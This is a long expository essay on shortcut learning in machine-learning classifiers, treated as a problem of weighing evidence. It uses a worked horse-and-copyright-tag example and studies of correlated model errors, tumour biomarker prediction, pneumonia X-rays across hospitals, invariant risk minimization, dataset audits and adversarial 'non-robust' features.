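Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out the equivalent problem for people. A newcomer to a subject hears one expert, X, support a claim and then hears a second expert, Y, agree. The combined likelihood ratio is X's ratio multiplied by this one:

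P(Y agrees, if X supports the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, if X supports the claim and it is false)

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities are 1, so the agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" and notes that two experts may both be reflecting some third party. Goldman adds that Y can be as reliable as X and still add nothing, since a follower who copies every opinion has the same record.

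A shared cue can have the same effect as the third party. Suppose two programs answer "horse" if and only if they detect the tag, and each answer has a likelihood ratio of 80. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6,400, but the correct ratio for both answers together is still 80.

The invented classifier also identifies some horses without the tag, so a second classifier's agreement can add evidence. Suppose the second classifier has the same success rates, and its errors on untagged pictures are unrelated to those of the first. Both will answer "horse" for all 42 tagged pictures, about 78 untagged horse pictures and about 2 untagged pictures of other things. That is about 118 horses and 4 mistakes, so the combined likelihood ratio is about 118. This is much higher than the 14.5 for one classifier, but only a little more than half of what two fully independent classifiers would provide.

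All of the improvement comes from the untagged pictures. When both classifiers answer "horse" for one of these, they are right about 98% of the time, compared with 74% for one classifier alone. For tagged pictures the figure stays at 95%, because even a hundred classifiers with this shortcut would agree on the same two wrong answers. Tag-driven answers, which were more reliable than the others with one classifier, are therefore less reliable once two have to agree.

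Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

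Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and a mistake in the answer key would make several good models "wrong" in the same way. Kim and colleagues' figures therefore don't show that the models share shortcuts, but they do show that we can't simply multiply the models' likelihood ratios, whatever the reason for the shared errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasts. On 568 questions about whether some event would happen, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Again, part of the correlation may not come from shared flaws. Two sensible forecasters who both give an event an 80% chance will make the same error if it doesn't happen.

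Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This method marked a wrong answer as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

Disagreement between models can reveal a shortcut. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained sets of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9). In one version, they coloured most or all of the training pictures by group. They then tested the networks on zeros, which belonged to none of the groups. The networks trained on coloured digits usually gave conflicting answers, each with almost complete confidence. Those trained on plain digits varied more in confidence and seldom disagreed so completely.

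The networks disagreed less when the cue was a single coloured pixel instead. When that pixel was in every training picture, they came to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues accept that all the networks may learn the same shortcut, so agreement among retrained copies of a model doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### The claim that the model can recognise horses

The discovery does much more to weaken the claim that the classifier can recognise horses. We can see how much by comparing two simple hypotheses about how it works. Under the first, it detects horses, answering "horse" for 70% of horse pictures and 5% of other pictures, whether or not they are tagged. Under the second, it detects tags, answering "horse" for every tagged picture and a random 5% of the rest.

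Before anyone noticed the tags, the obvious alternative to detecting horses was guessing. If a program that guesses answers "horse" for 5% of pictures, then a correct answer for a horse picture is 14 times as probable if the classifier detects horses. Each correct answer therefore looked like good evidence of ability. Tag detection is a much stronger rival, because it also predicts correct answers for tagged horse pictures:

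| Picture that the classifier labels "horse" | Probability if it detects horses | Probability if it detects tags | Likelihood ratio in favour of detecting horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse | 70% | 100% | 0.7 |
| Untagged horse | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Tagged car | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

A correct answer for a tagged horse picture now counts slightly against the claim that the classifier detects horses, although a "horse" answer for a tagged picture still has a 95% chance of being right. The bottom row shows why pasting the tag onto a picture of a car is so informative. If someone began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of horse detection, a single "horse" answer for a tagged car would lower the odds to 9 to 20, a probability of 31%.

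The classifier must be using the tag and something else, because neither hypothesis fits its whole record. If it only detected horses, the chance of it labelling all 40 tagged horses correctly would be less than one in a million. If it only detected tags, it would have found about 8 of the 160 untagged horses, but it found 112.

To judge the model's ability, people should therefore set the tagged pictures aside. This removes 40 of its 152 correct "horse" answers and leaves 112, with a success rate of 70% on untagged horses. That is still decent evidence that it can recognise horses, unless the untagged pictures contain another shortcut, such as riding hurdles. To check for this, one could repeat the comparison with "it detects hurdles" as the rival hypothesis.

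### Tumour grade and cancer biomarkers

In one real case, from cancer research, an expert can often see the cue. Pathologists examine stained slices of tumour under a microscope and give each tumour a grade, which describes how abnormal it looks. Doctors choosing a treatment may also need to know the tumour's biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, and identifying these normally takes a molecular test. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict biomarkers from images of the slices.

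Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such models in a 2026 paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), the study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Many biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude one another. Several models had high overall accuracy, but their performance often depended on related biomarkers, the tumour's grade or its total number of mutations.

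The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of mutations in the BRAF gene, which often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A model can learn to predict a BRAF mutation from signs of MSI, which works only when the two occur together. Kim Branson, a co-author of the study, compared this to "predicting rain by looking at umbrellas". Umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but a prediction based on them adds no information for someone who can already see them.

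For certain prediction tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone gave around 75%. The University of Warwick calls both figures "accuracy scores" but doesn't name the biomarker or the exact measure. Getting 80% of answers right is different from having an AUC of 0.80, and neither figure is enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The comparison with grade is still useful, because a pathologist normally knows the grade before running the model. If the model used only the grade, its output would add no evidence. The gap of about five points suggests that these models used other information too, but it doesn't measure how much they would add to what the pathologist already knows. A model and a grade-based rule might make mistakes on different patients, so using both could work better than either alone. To find out, researchers would need the likelihood ratio of the model's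 output among tumours of the same grade.

The researchers did test the models within such groups, for example among only high-grade breast cancers or only MSI-positive tumours. The University of Warwick reports that accuracy fell substantially. Another invented example shows why a shortcut would have this effect, and why the choice of measure matters. Suppose 80 of 100 high-grade tumours and 20 of 100 low-grade tumours have a certain mutation. A program that reports the mutation in every high-grade tumour and no others is right about 160 of the 200 tumours, or 80%. It reports the mutation in 80% of the tumours that have it and 20% of those that don't, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

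The program gives the same answer for every high-grade tumour, so its likelihood ratio within this group is 1. It is still correct for 80% of them, because 80% have the mutation. A researcher who checked only accuracy would miss the problem, but the AUC within the group would be 0.5, no better than chance.

A fall in performance within subgroups doesn't always show that a model used the wrong feature. The Pathologist describes the study's ideal model as one that predicts a biomarker only from its biological effects on the tissue. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, a higher grade is one of those effects. Comparing only tumours of the same grade would then remove some of the genuine signal along with any shortcut. The pathologist would still learn less from the model than its overall score suggests, but it would be harsh to call its use of those effects cheating.

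MSI causes a more serious problem for doctors, because MSI and BRAF can call for different treatments. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers as saying that a model unable to tell them apart may have a high overall AUC but "lacks clinical utility". That is right for choosing a treatment, because a doctor with an MSI-positive patient needs to know whether the tumour also has a BRAF mutation. But a laboratory deciding which of several thousand stored samples to test first could make good use of a model that finds BRAF mutations through MSI, provided that the two go together in those samples as they did when the model was tested. The researchers accept that such models can help with screening and triage, but say that they should not replace molecular tests.

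## Why the same shortcut can be reliable in one environment and not in another

The weight of a classifier's answer depends partly on where people use the classifier. In the invented archive, a "horse" answer had a likelihood ratio of about 14.5, partly because copyright tags there tended to appear in pictures of horses. The same answer from the same classifier could have much less weight in another environment (a setting with its own statistical relation between tags and horses).

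### The tag classifier in two new archives

The classifier answers "horse" for every tagged picture, for 70% of untagged horse pictures and for 5% of untagged pictures of other things. Suppose its owner tries it on two new archives, each with 200 horse pictures and 800 others. The first archive has tags on a fifth of the horse pictures and a fifth of the others, and the second has no tags.

| | Original archive | Tags on a fifth of everything | No tags |
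|---|---|---|---|
| Horse pictures labelled "horse" | 152 of 200 | 152 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Other pictures labelled "horse" | 42 of 800 | 192 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "horse" answer | 14.5 | 3.2 | 14 |
| Share of tagged "horse" answers that are right | 95% | 20% | – |
| Share of untagged "horse" answers that are right | 74% | 78% | 78% |

In the first new archive, only 20% of the tagged "horse" answers are right. Horses also make up 20% of the archive, so these answers are no evidence of a horse. The untagged answers are as reliable as before.

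Removing the tags does little harm, because the classifier can still find most horses without them. The damage comes from tags on pictures without horses. The first new archive has 160 of these, and the classifier labels them all "horse". Without the tags, it would have mislabelled about eight of them. It still finds 152 horses, so an owner who counted only those would not notice the errors.

A missing cue causes errors when a model has little other evidence to use, or has learned to treat the cue's absence as evidence against the target. In the archive without tags, a classifier that answered "horse" only for tagged pictures would miss all 200 horses. Its "no horse" answers would not be evidence that a picture had no horse, because it would give that answer for every picture there.

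*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes how this could happen in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A network trained on X-rays of treated patients might learn to detect the tube. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, it could then miss the people who most need help.

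### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

That study mainly examined pneumonia. Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

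One network was trained on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. Each was then tested on new X-rays from every source. The scores are AUCs.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

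The networks trained at only one of the two large sites did clearly worse at the other. Their lower scores in Indiana could have been due to chance, because the data from there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

When tested separately on NIH and Mount Sinai patients, the network trained on both sources did about as well as the networks trained at those sites. Its AUC of 0.931 on the combined test makes it seem far better than the other two. An AUC is the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and in the combined test most positives came from Mount Sinai and most negatives from the NIH. A network could therefore rank most pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at them, gave an AUC of 0.861.

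For each test, Zech and colleagues set the threshold so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. From the error rates they report, a positive output from the jointly trained network had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in the combined test, 1.7 at Mount Sinai, 1.3 in Indiana and 1.2 at the NIH. Such a low threshold makes positives weak evidence anywhere, but they were still much weaker at each site than the combined figure suggests.

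The researchers trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal tokens that mark left and right were especially influential, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

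This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. All five had 10,000 patients from each of the two large sites and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and they differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both sites | AUC in Indiana |
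|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two sites. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana scores seem to fall as the imbalance grows, but with so few cases it is hard to be sure the imbalance made the networks worse there.

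This experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drops between hospitals, which had other possible causes. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used. Most of its X-rays also came from portable machines, used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

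A single hospital can contain more than one environment. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a network built for this hospital alone could still have used the scanner as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

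### Cues that keep the same relation to the target

If a shortcut's relation to the target changes between environments, those changes could help developers find it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method, IRM, based on this idea. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% do in another's. Pasture is a good sign of a cow in both countries, but the strength of the connection varies, while a cow's shape is the same everywhere. Developers usually shuffle such collections together before training, which destroys the information about these differences.

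IRM keeps the collections separate and looks for features that satisfy this condition:

P(target, given the features) is the same in every environment

The tag fails this test. A tagged picture had a 95% chance of showing a horse in the original archive and a 20% chance in the first new one. In practice, IRM trains a network to minimise this quantity, added up over all the training environments:

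error in the environment + λ × mismatch in the environment

The mismatch measures how steeply the error would change if someone rescaled the network's output for that environment alone. If the features have the same relation to the target everywhere, one scale suits every environment and the mismatch is zero. The number λ sets how much weight the mismatch gets relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so even a network that read every digit correctly would score only 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

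A digit's shape had a likelihood ratio of about 3 in every environment. Colour had a ratio of 4 in one training environment and 9 in the other, so it was the better cue in both, but its ratio in the test environment was one ninth. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey digits scored 73.0% in the test, so IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour, even though nobody had specified colour as the cue to ignore.

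When the target's frequency varies between environments, a constant likelihood ratio is a better test for judging evidence than IRM's condition. If pneumonia is much rarer at one hospital, the same cloudy patch on a lung is less likely to mean pneumonia there, even if the patch is a genuine sign of the disease. The probability of the target given the cue has changed, but the likelihood ratio may be the same.

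*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) raises a more serious objection. It analyses a mathematical model in which some features have a fixed relation to the target and others vary. In the simplest, linear version of the model, IRM is sure to find the fixed features only if there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise its solution still relies on varying features. The digits were an easy case because they had two environments and only one varying feature, colour. X-rays from different hospitals can vary in dozens of ways, and researchers seldom have data from that many hospitals.

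For more complex networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a network can satisfy IRM almost perfectly and closely match the ideal network on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinary network in a sufficiently different environment. If the varying cues reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training will usually produce one. Even so, a good IRM score can't guarantee that a network has no shortcut.

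A cue may also pass the test because the environments share a flaw, such as the difference in posture in both of DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 datasets. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) warns that features can be stable across environments because of common equipment or preprocessing and still contribute little or nothing to predicting the target. It proposes checking whether changing or removing a feature consistently affects the model's predictions. This would exclude features the model ignores, but removing a tag would affect the horse classifier's answers in any archive, so someone would still have to check whether tags and horses occur together.

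### Models with equal scores that behave differently

The coloured digits made a shortcut the best choice on the training data. In other cases the shortcut and the intended rule do equally well on the training data, and training may produce either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

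They illustrate the first kind of failure with a network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew that the picture didn't show. In that case, a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse, and any well-trained network should have much the same defect. When the problem is underspecification, networks with the same design and training data can have different defects.

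D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models had equivalent scores on ordinary tests, but their scores differed on tests designed to resemble real use. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Changing the seed alone could produce models that used different shortcuts.

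A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients should therefore not assume that the next version will do as well, even if the developer retrained it on the same data and reports the same score. The hospital tested only one set of weights. However, a model without the shortcut may exist among those with equally good scores. If so, the developer can avoid the shortcut without losing accuracy, but needs a way to recognise that model.

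### Finding shortcuts in the data

One way to find shortcuts is to examine the data before training anything. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduced an audit called G-AUDIT that gives each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, two scores. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

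utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known

Detectability is how well a network can infer an attribute from the input. An attribute must be both detectable and related to the label to be a likely shortcut, since a network can't use a cue it can't detect, and an unrelated cue doesn't help it predict the label.

In 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, the attributes with the highest combined scores for utility and detectability were the year of collection and the original height and width of the picture. The researchers cropped and resized every picture to the same dimensions, but traces of the original size remained. A picture's original size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the picture came from. Skin colour was moderately detectable and had a utility of zero. Age had some utility but was hard to detect.

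To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily detected artificial cue to the pictures, trained networks on them, and then reversed the cue's relation to the label. For a cue as useful as picture size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They call this an approximate worst case. The estimate is pessimistic because a real cue is more likely to disappear in a new clinic than to reverse completely.

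The audit found similar risks in other kinds of data. For two of the three tasks that involved detecting stigmatising language in doctors' notes, the medical specialty was a more useful cue than the patient's race or sex. In intensive-care records, the most detectable attributes included whether measurements such as temperature were missing. By training hundreds of models, researchers confirmed that an earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly imperceptible artefacts they had planted in images.

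G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes, so it would have missed the copyright tags on the horse pictures unless someone had recorded them. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sign. A ventilator, for example, is highly detectable in intensive-care records and is also good evidence of how ill the patient is. Drenkow and colleagues accept that subject experts have to make this judgement.

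### Removing shortcuts from a trained model

Delzer and Bender compared five methods of correcting a model that has already learned a shortcut. They deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and in the most severe versions the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the pictures. One dataset contained tissue samples from two hospitals whose slides had different colours, and cancer was far more common in the samples from one hospital.

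They divided each test set into four groups, according to whether the target and the cue were present, and averaged accuracy across the groups. A model that uses only the cue scores about 50% on this measure. The table gives results for these severe versions and for a naturally collected set of ovarian follicle pictures (follicles are the small sacs in which eggs develop).

| Task | Cue | Ordinary validation accuracy | Group average before correction | After CFKD | After the best other method |
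|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's slide colour | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Maturity of a follicle | Size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

The most consistent method is counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. A program alters a picture slightly until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher who knows the subject checks whether the relevant feature has changed too. If the prediction is now "smiling" but only the watermark is different, the teacher labels the new picture "not smiling" and adds it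 to the training data. CFKD can reveal reliance on something missing from a picture. Bender and colleagues point out that a heatmap can't highlight what isn't there.

Delzer and Bender both helped to develop CFKD, so their test of it is not independent. They also gave CFKD an advantage by replacing the human teacher with a network trained on data without the shortcut. Nobody would have such a network in practice, although a human expert might do the job equally well. One rival method retrains only the last layer of a network, using equal numbers of pictures from each group. In most of the tests it had just 32 pictures to learn from, and the original network already classified nearly all of them correctly, which left little to correct.

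The other four methods also relied on extra information, namely which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get this information from SpRAy, the heatmap-sorting method. It gave usable results for only five of the nine dataset versions, often after much manual adjustment. In the smiling data, only 20% of the 30 pictures it put in one of the rare groups belonged there. For the tissue samples, it sometimes picked out a black bar across a few slides instead of the difference in colour.

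Choosing the best corrected model was hard even with the right information, because the validation sets had only two pictures in each rare group. A single picture could change the average accuracy across groups by 12.5 percentage points. In a milder version of the tissue data, CFKD left that average at 75.4% and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Developers can often reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, but to find out whether they have succeeded, they need examples in which the usual link between cue and target doesn't hold.

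### Which population counts as the environment

These comparisons assume we know which environment a prediction belongs to, but a single picture belongs to many populations at once. Suppose someone merges the original archive with the one that has tags on a fifth of everything. The merged archive contains 242 tagged pictures, of which 80 show horses, so a tagged "horse" answer is right 33% of the time, compared with 95% in the original archive and 20% in the other. Which of the three figures applies to a particular tagged picture?

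The right reliability figure depends on what the user knows. Someone who can't tell which archive the picture came from should use the merged figure of 33%, but someone who knows it came from the original archive should use 95%, because the merged figure ignores that information. None of these numbers is the classifier's one true reliability that the others approximate.

The same reasoning applies to the pneumonia network. Its likelihood ratio of 3.2 in the combined test would be right for a doctor who had an X-ray from one of the two sites but didn't know which. A doctor at Mount Sinai can already take the hospital's high pneumonia rate into account. For that doctor, the right ratio is 1.7, because using 3.2 would count the hospital's rate twice.

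This favours the narrowest population the user can identify, such as patients on one ward with X-rays from one machine. But a narrower population has fewer past cases to learn from, and the narrowest contains only the patient in question. There is no exact rule for how narrow the population should be. A sensible compromise is to separate groups when there is reason to think that the cue, the target or the relation between them differs, and to combine them otherwise.

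A developer who doesn't know where people will use a model has to consider a wider range of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a model by its error in the worst possible environment, including hypothetical ones such as a world where someone has switched off the Sun. They exclude changes that would alter how the target depends on its causes, since no model could cope with those. The horse classifier fails by this standard because someone could put tags on pictures of cars. This failure is evidence against the claim that the classifier can recognise horses, but it gives a librarian whose archive doesn't change no reason to doubt a "horse" answer.

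### What to check before using a model

The most useful check is to test the model on labelled cases from the place where people will use it, collected as they would be in normal use. The test needs enough positive cases to give a precise estimate. Indiana had only 39, so the jointly trained pneumonia network's AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Another check is to compare the model with a rule that uses only the hospital, department or scanner. If that rule does nearly as well, much of the model's score may reflect no new information about the patient.

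D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that go further:

- A stratified test compares scores between groups, such as X-rays from different scanners.
- A shifted test measures the average score on data that differ in a chosen way, such as pictures from a new camera.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in an input, such as a tag, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

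If users already suspect a cue, they can count how often it occurs with and without the target in the new setting. They don't need to run the model for this. In the archive where a fifth of all pictures have a tag, a sample of a few hundred would be enough to show that tags are no more common on pictures of horses than on other pictures.

Users should repeat these checks when the hospital buys a new scanner, changes which patients it scans or receives a retrained model. Between checks, they can track how often the model gives each answer, which requires no labels. The horse classifier answers "horse" for 19% of the pictures in the original archive and 34% in the archive where pictures of many kinds of objects, including cars and sofas, have tags. An increase like that could mean that there are more horses, but it is a good reason to look at some of the pictures. A steady rate doesn't show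 that the model is still accurate, because in the archive without tags the rate would be 18% whether or not the missing tags had affected its accuracy.

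## Predictive features that humans cannot see

People can easily count how often a visible cue, such as a copyright tag, occurs with and without the target. They can't do this for a cue they can't see, and they may not think to do it for one that seems unrelated to the target. Such a cue may be an artefact that the camera, the clinic or the software added to the picture, or it may be a real sign of the target that nobody has noticed before. Discovering that a model relies on the cue doesn't show which it is.

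Clever Hans relied on a cue that nobody could see until Pfungst learned to spot it. Before then, it would have been equally wrong to conclude that Hans could calculate or that his correct answers were luck.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Some of the best evidence that networks use features people can't see comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a famous case in which researchers added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. A network then classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no change. Many researchers attributed such errors to networks fitting random quirks of their training pictures.

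Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different explanation. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including cats, dogs and ships, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the collection.
2. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and picked a category at random, say "cat".
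3. They altered the pixels very slightly until the network classified the picture as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
4. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and put it in a new training set.
5. After doing this for the whole collection, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with the right labels.

The new network correctly classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures. Guessing would have given 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On a set of larger pictures taken from ImageNet, training on the mislabelled set gave 87.9% accuracy and normal training gave 96.6%.

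A person who studied the mislabelled pictures would have learned nothing from them, because a dog was as likely to have the label "ship" as "cat". The network had to learn from the slight alterations. It went on to recognise real cats, so the alterations must have had something in common with ordinary pictures of cats.

The alterations in this experiment might also have slightly strengthened features that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues mention a later analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. Their second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem. They chose the new categories by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat" and every cat a "ship". Anyone who learned from the visible animals would then call every real dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The network correctly classified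 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 64.4% of the ImageNet ones. These scores are lower, but they are better evidence because the visible features favoured the wrong answers.

Ilyas and colleagues call what the network had learned "non-robust features". A feature, f, is any number that can be calculated from a picture, x. If there are two categories, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, then:

- f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero;
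- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each picture.

Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f(x) is the value of a feature for image x. A feature that measures pointed ears averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and small changes to the pixels can shift it by only 0.1. The average of y × f(x) falls from 1 to 0.9, so the feature is robust. A feature that measures some faint texture averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, so it is useful, but the same small changes can shift it by 1. Its average of y × f(x) falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so it is non-robust because it then predicts the wrong animal on average.

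Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two. It rewards a network for using anything that correlates with the label, and gives no preference to features people recognise, such as ears. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to features that generalise to new pictures. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Of five network designs trained on the mislabelled pictures, those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

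The experiment is convincing evidence that these features are not random quirks of individual training pictures, but it does not show whether they are features of cats themselves. The ordinary test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a trace of how someone had gathered or compressed the photographs could have produced the same result.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make the features less alien than they seemed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of pictures from them alone. It denies that they are real features by this standard. The standard is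 demanding, since a feature could be useless for describing pictures in general and still be good evidence that a picture shows a cat.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs, citing adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks. A network trained on those examples did not become a good classifier. Fooling a network with an invisible change therefore does not by itself show that the network was using a feature of the world that humans cannot see.

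### Lens flares and birds' feathers

Buckner accepts that the features Ilyas and colleagues found are more than noise, but objects to the assumption that they must therefore be signal. They could be artefacts, which can be useful for prediction without being properties of the thing in the picture.

A lens flare, for example, shows where the light source is and how strong it is, but there was no row of glowing discs in front of the camera. Photographers aren't misled, because they know how lenses produce flares. Another of Buckner's examples is the overshoot that appears next to a sudden jump in a signal when someone approximates the signal by adding up smooth waves. The overshoot is an excellent guide to the jump's location but a bad guide to its height. An artefact can therefore be good evidence for one claim and misleading about another, and people who understand how it arises can tell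 which claim it supports.

Some features that people can't see are real rather than artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may have strong contrasts for them. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand a mating display.

Buckner also points out that what counts as an artefact depends on what someone is trying to do. A film director may add lens flares on purpose. An X-ray's contrast is a nuisance to a doctor looking for pneumonia, but an auditor can use it to work out which hospital the X-ray came from.

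Buckner uses "non-robust" less carefully, to mean that humans can't recognise the feature. Under the definition above, it means only that small changes can reverse the feature's relation to the label. A visible feature, such as a cat's whiskers, might therefore be easy to disrupt, and a feature people can't see might survive a lot of damage to the picture.

### The "Actually Smart Hans" problem

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries about the opposite of a Clever Hans. Suppose a network makes excellent predictions from a huge body of scientific data because it has found features that hold throughout the data but that humans have no concept for. The predictions are reliable, but scientists can't say why they are right or build a theory on them.

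One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network that predicted the movement of a simulated pendulum. It compressed the pendulum's past positions into three internal numbers, then used them to predict later positions. One number matched the damping, which makes the swings die away, and another matched the spring constant in the pendulum's equation. The network hardly used the third. It had arrived at the two quantities physicists use without being given them. But the researchers could recognise them only because they already knew what to plot the numbers against. If the network had found something as unfamiliar as quantum spin was before physicists had thought of it, the same plots would have puzzled the researchers.

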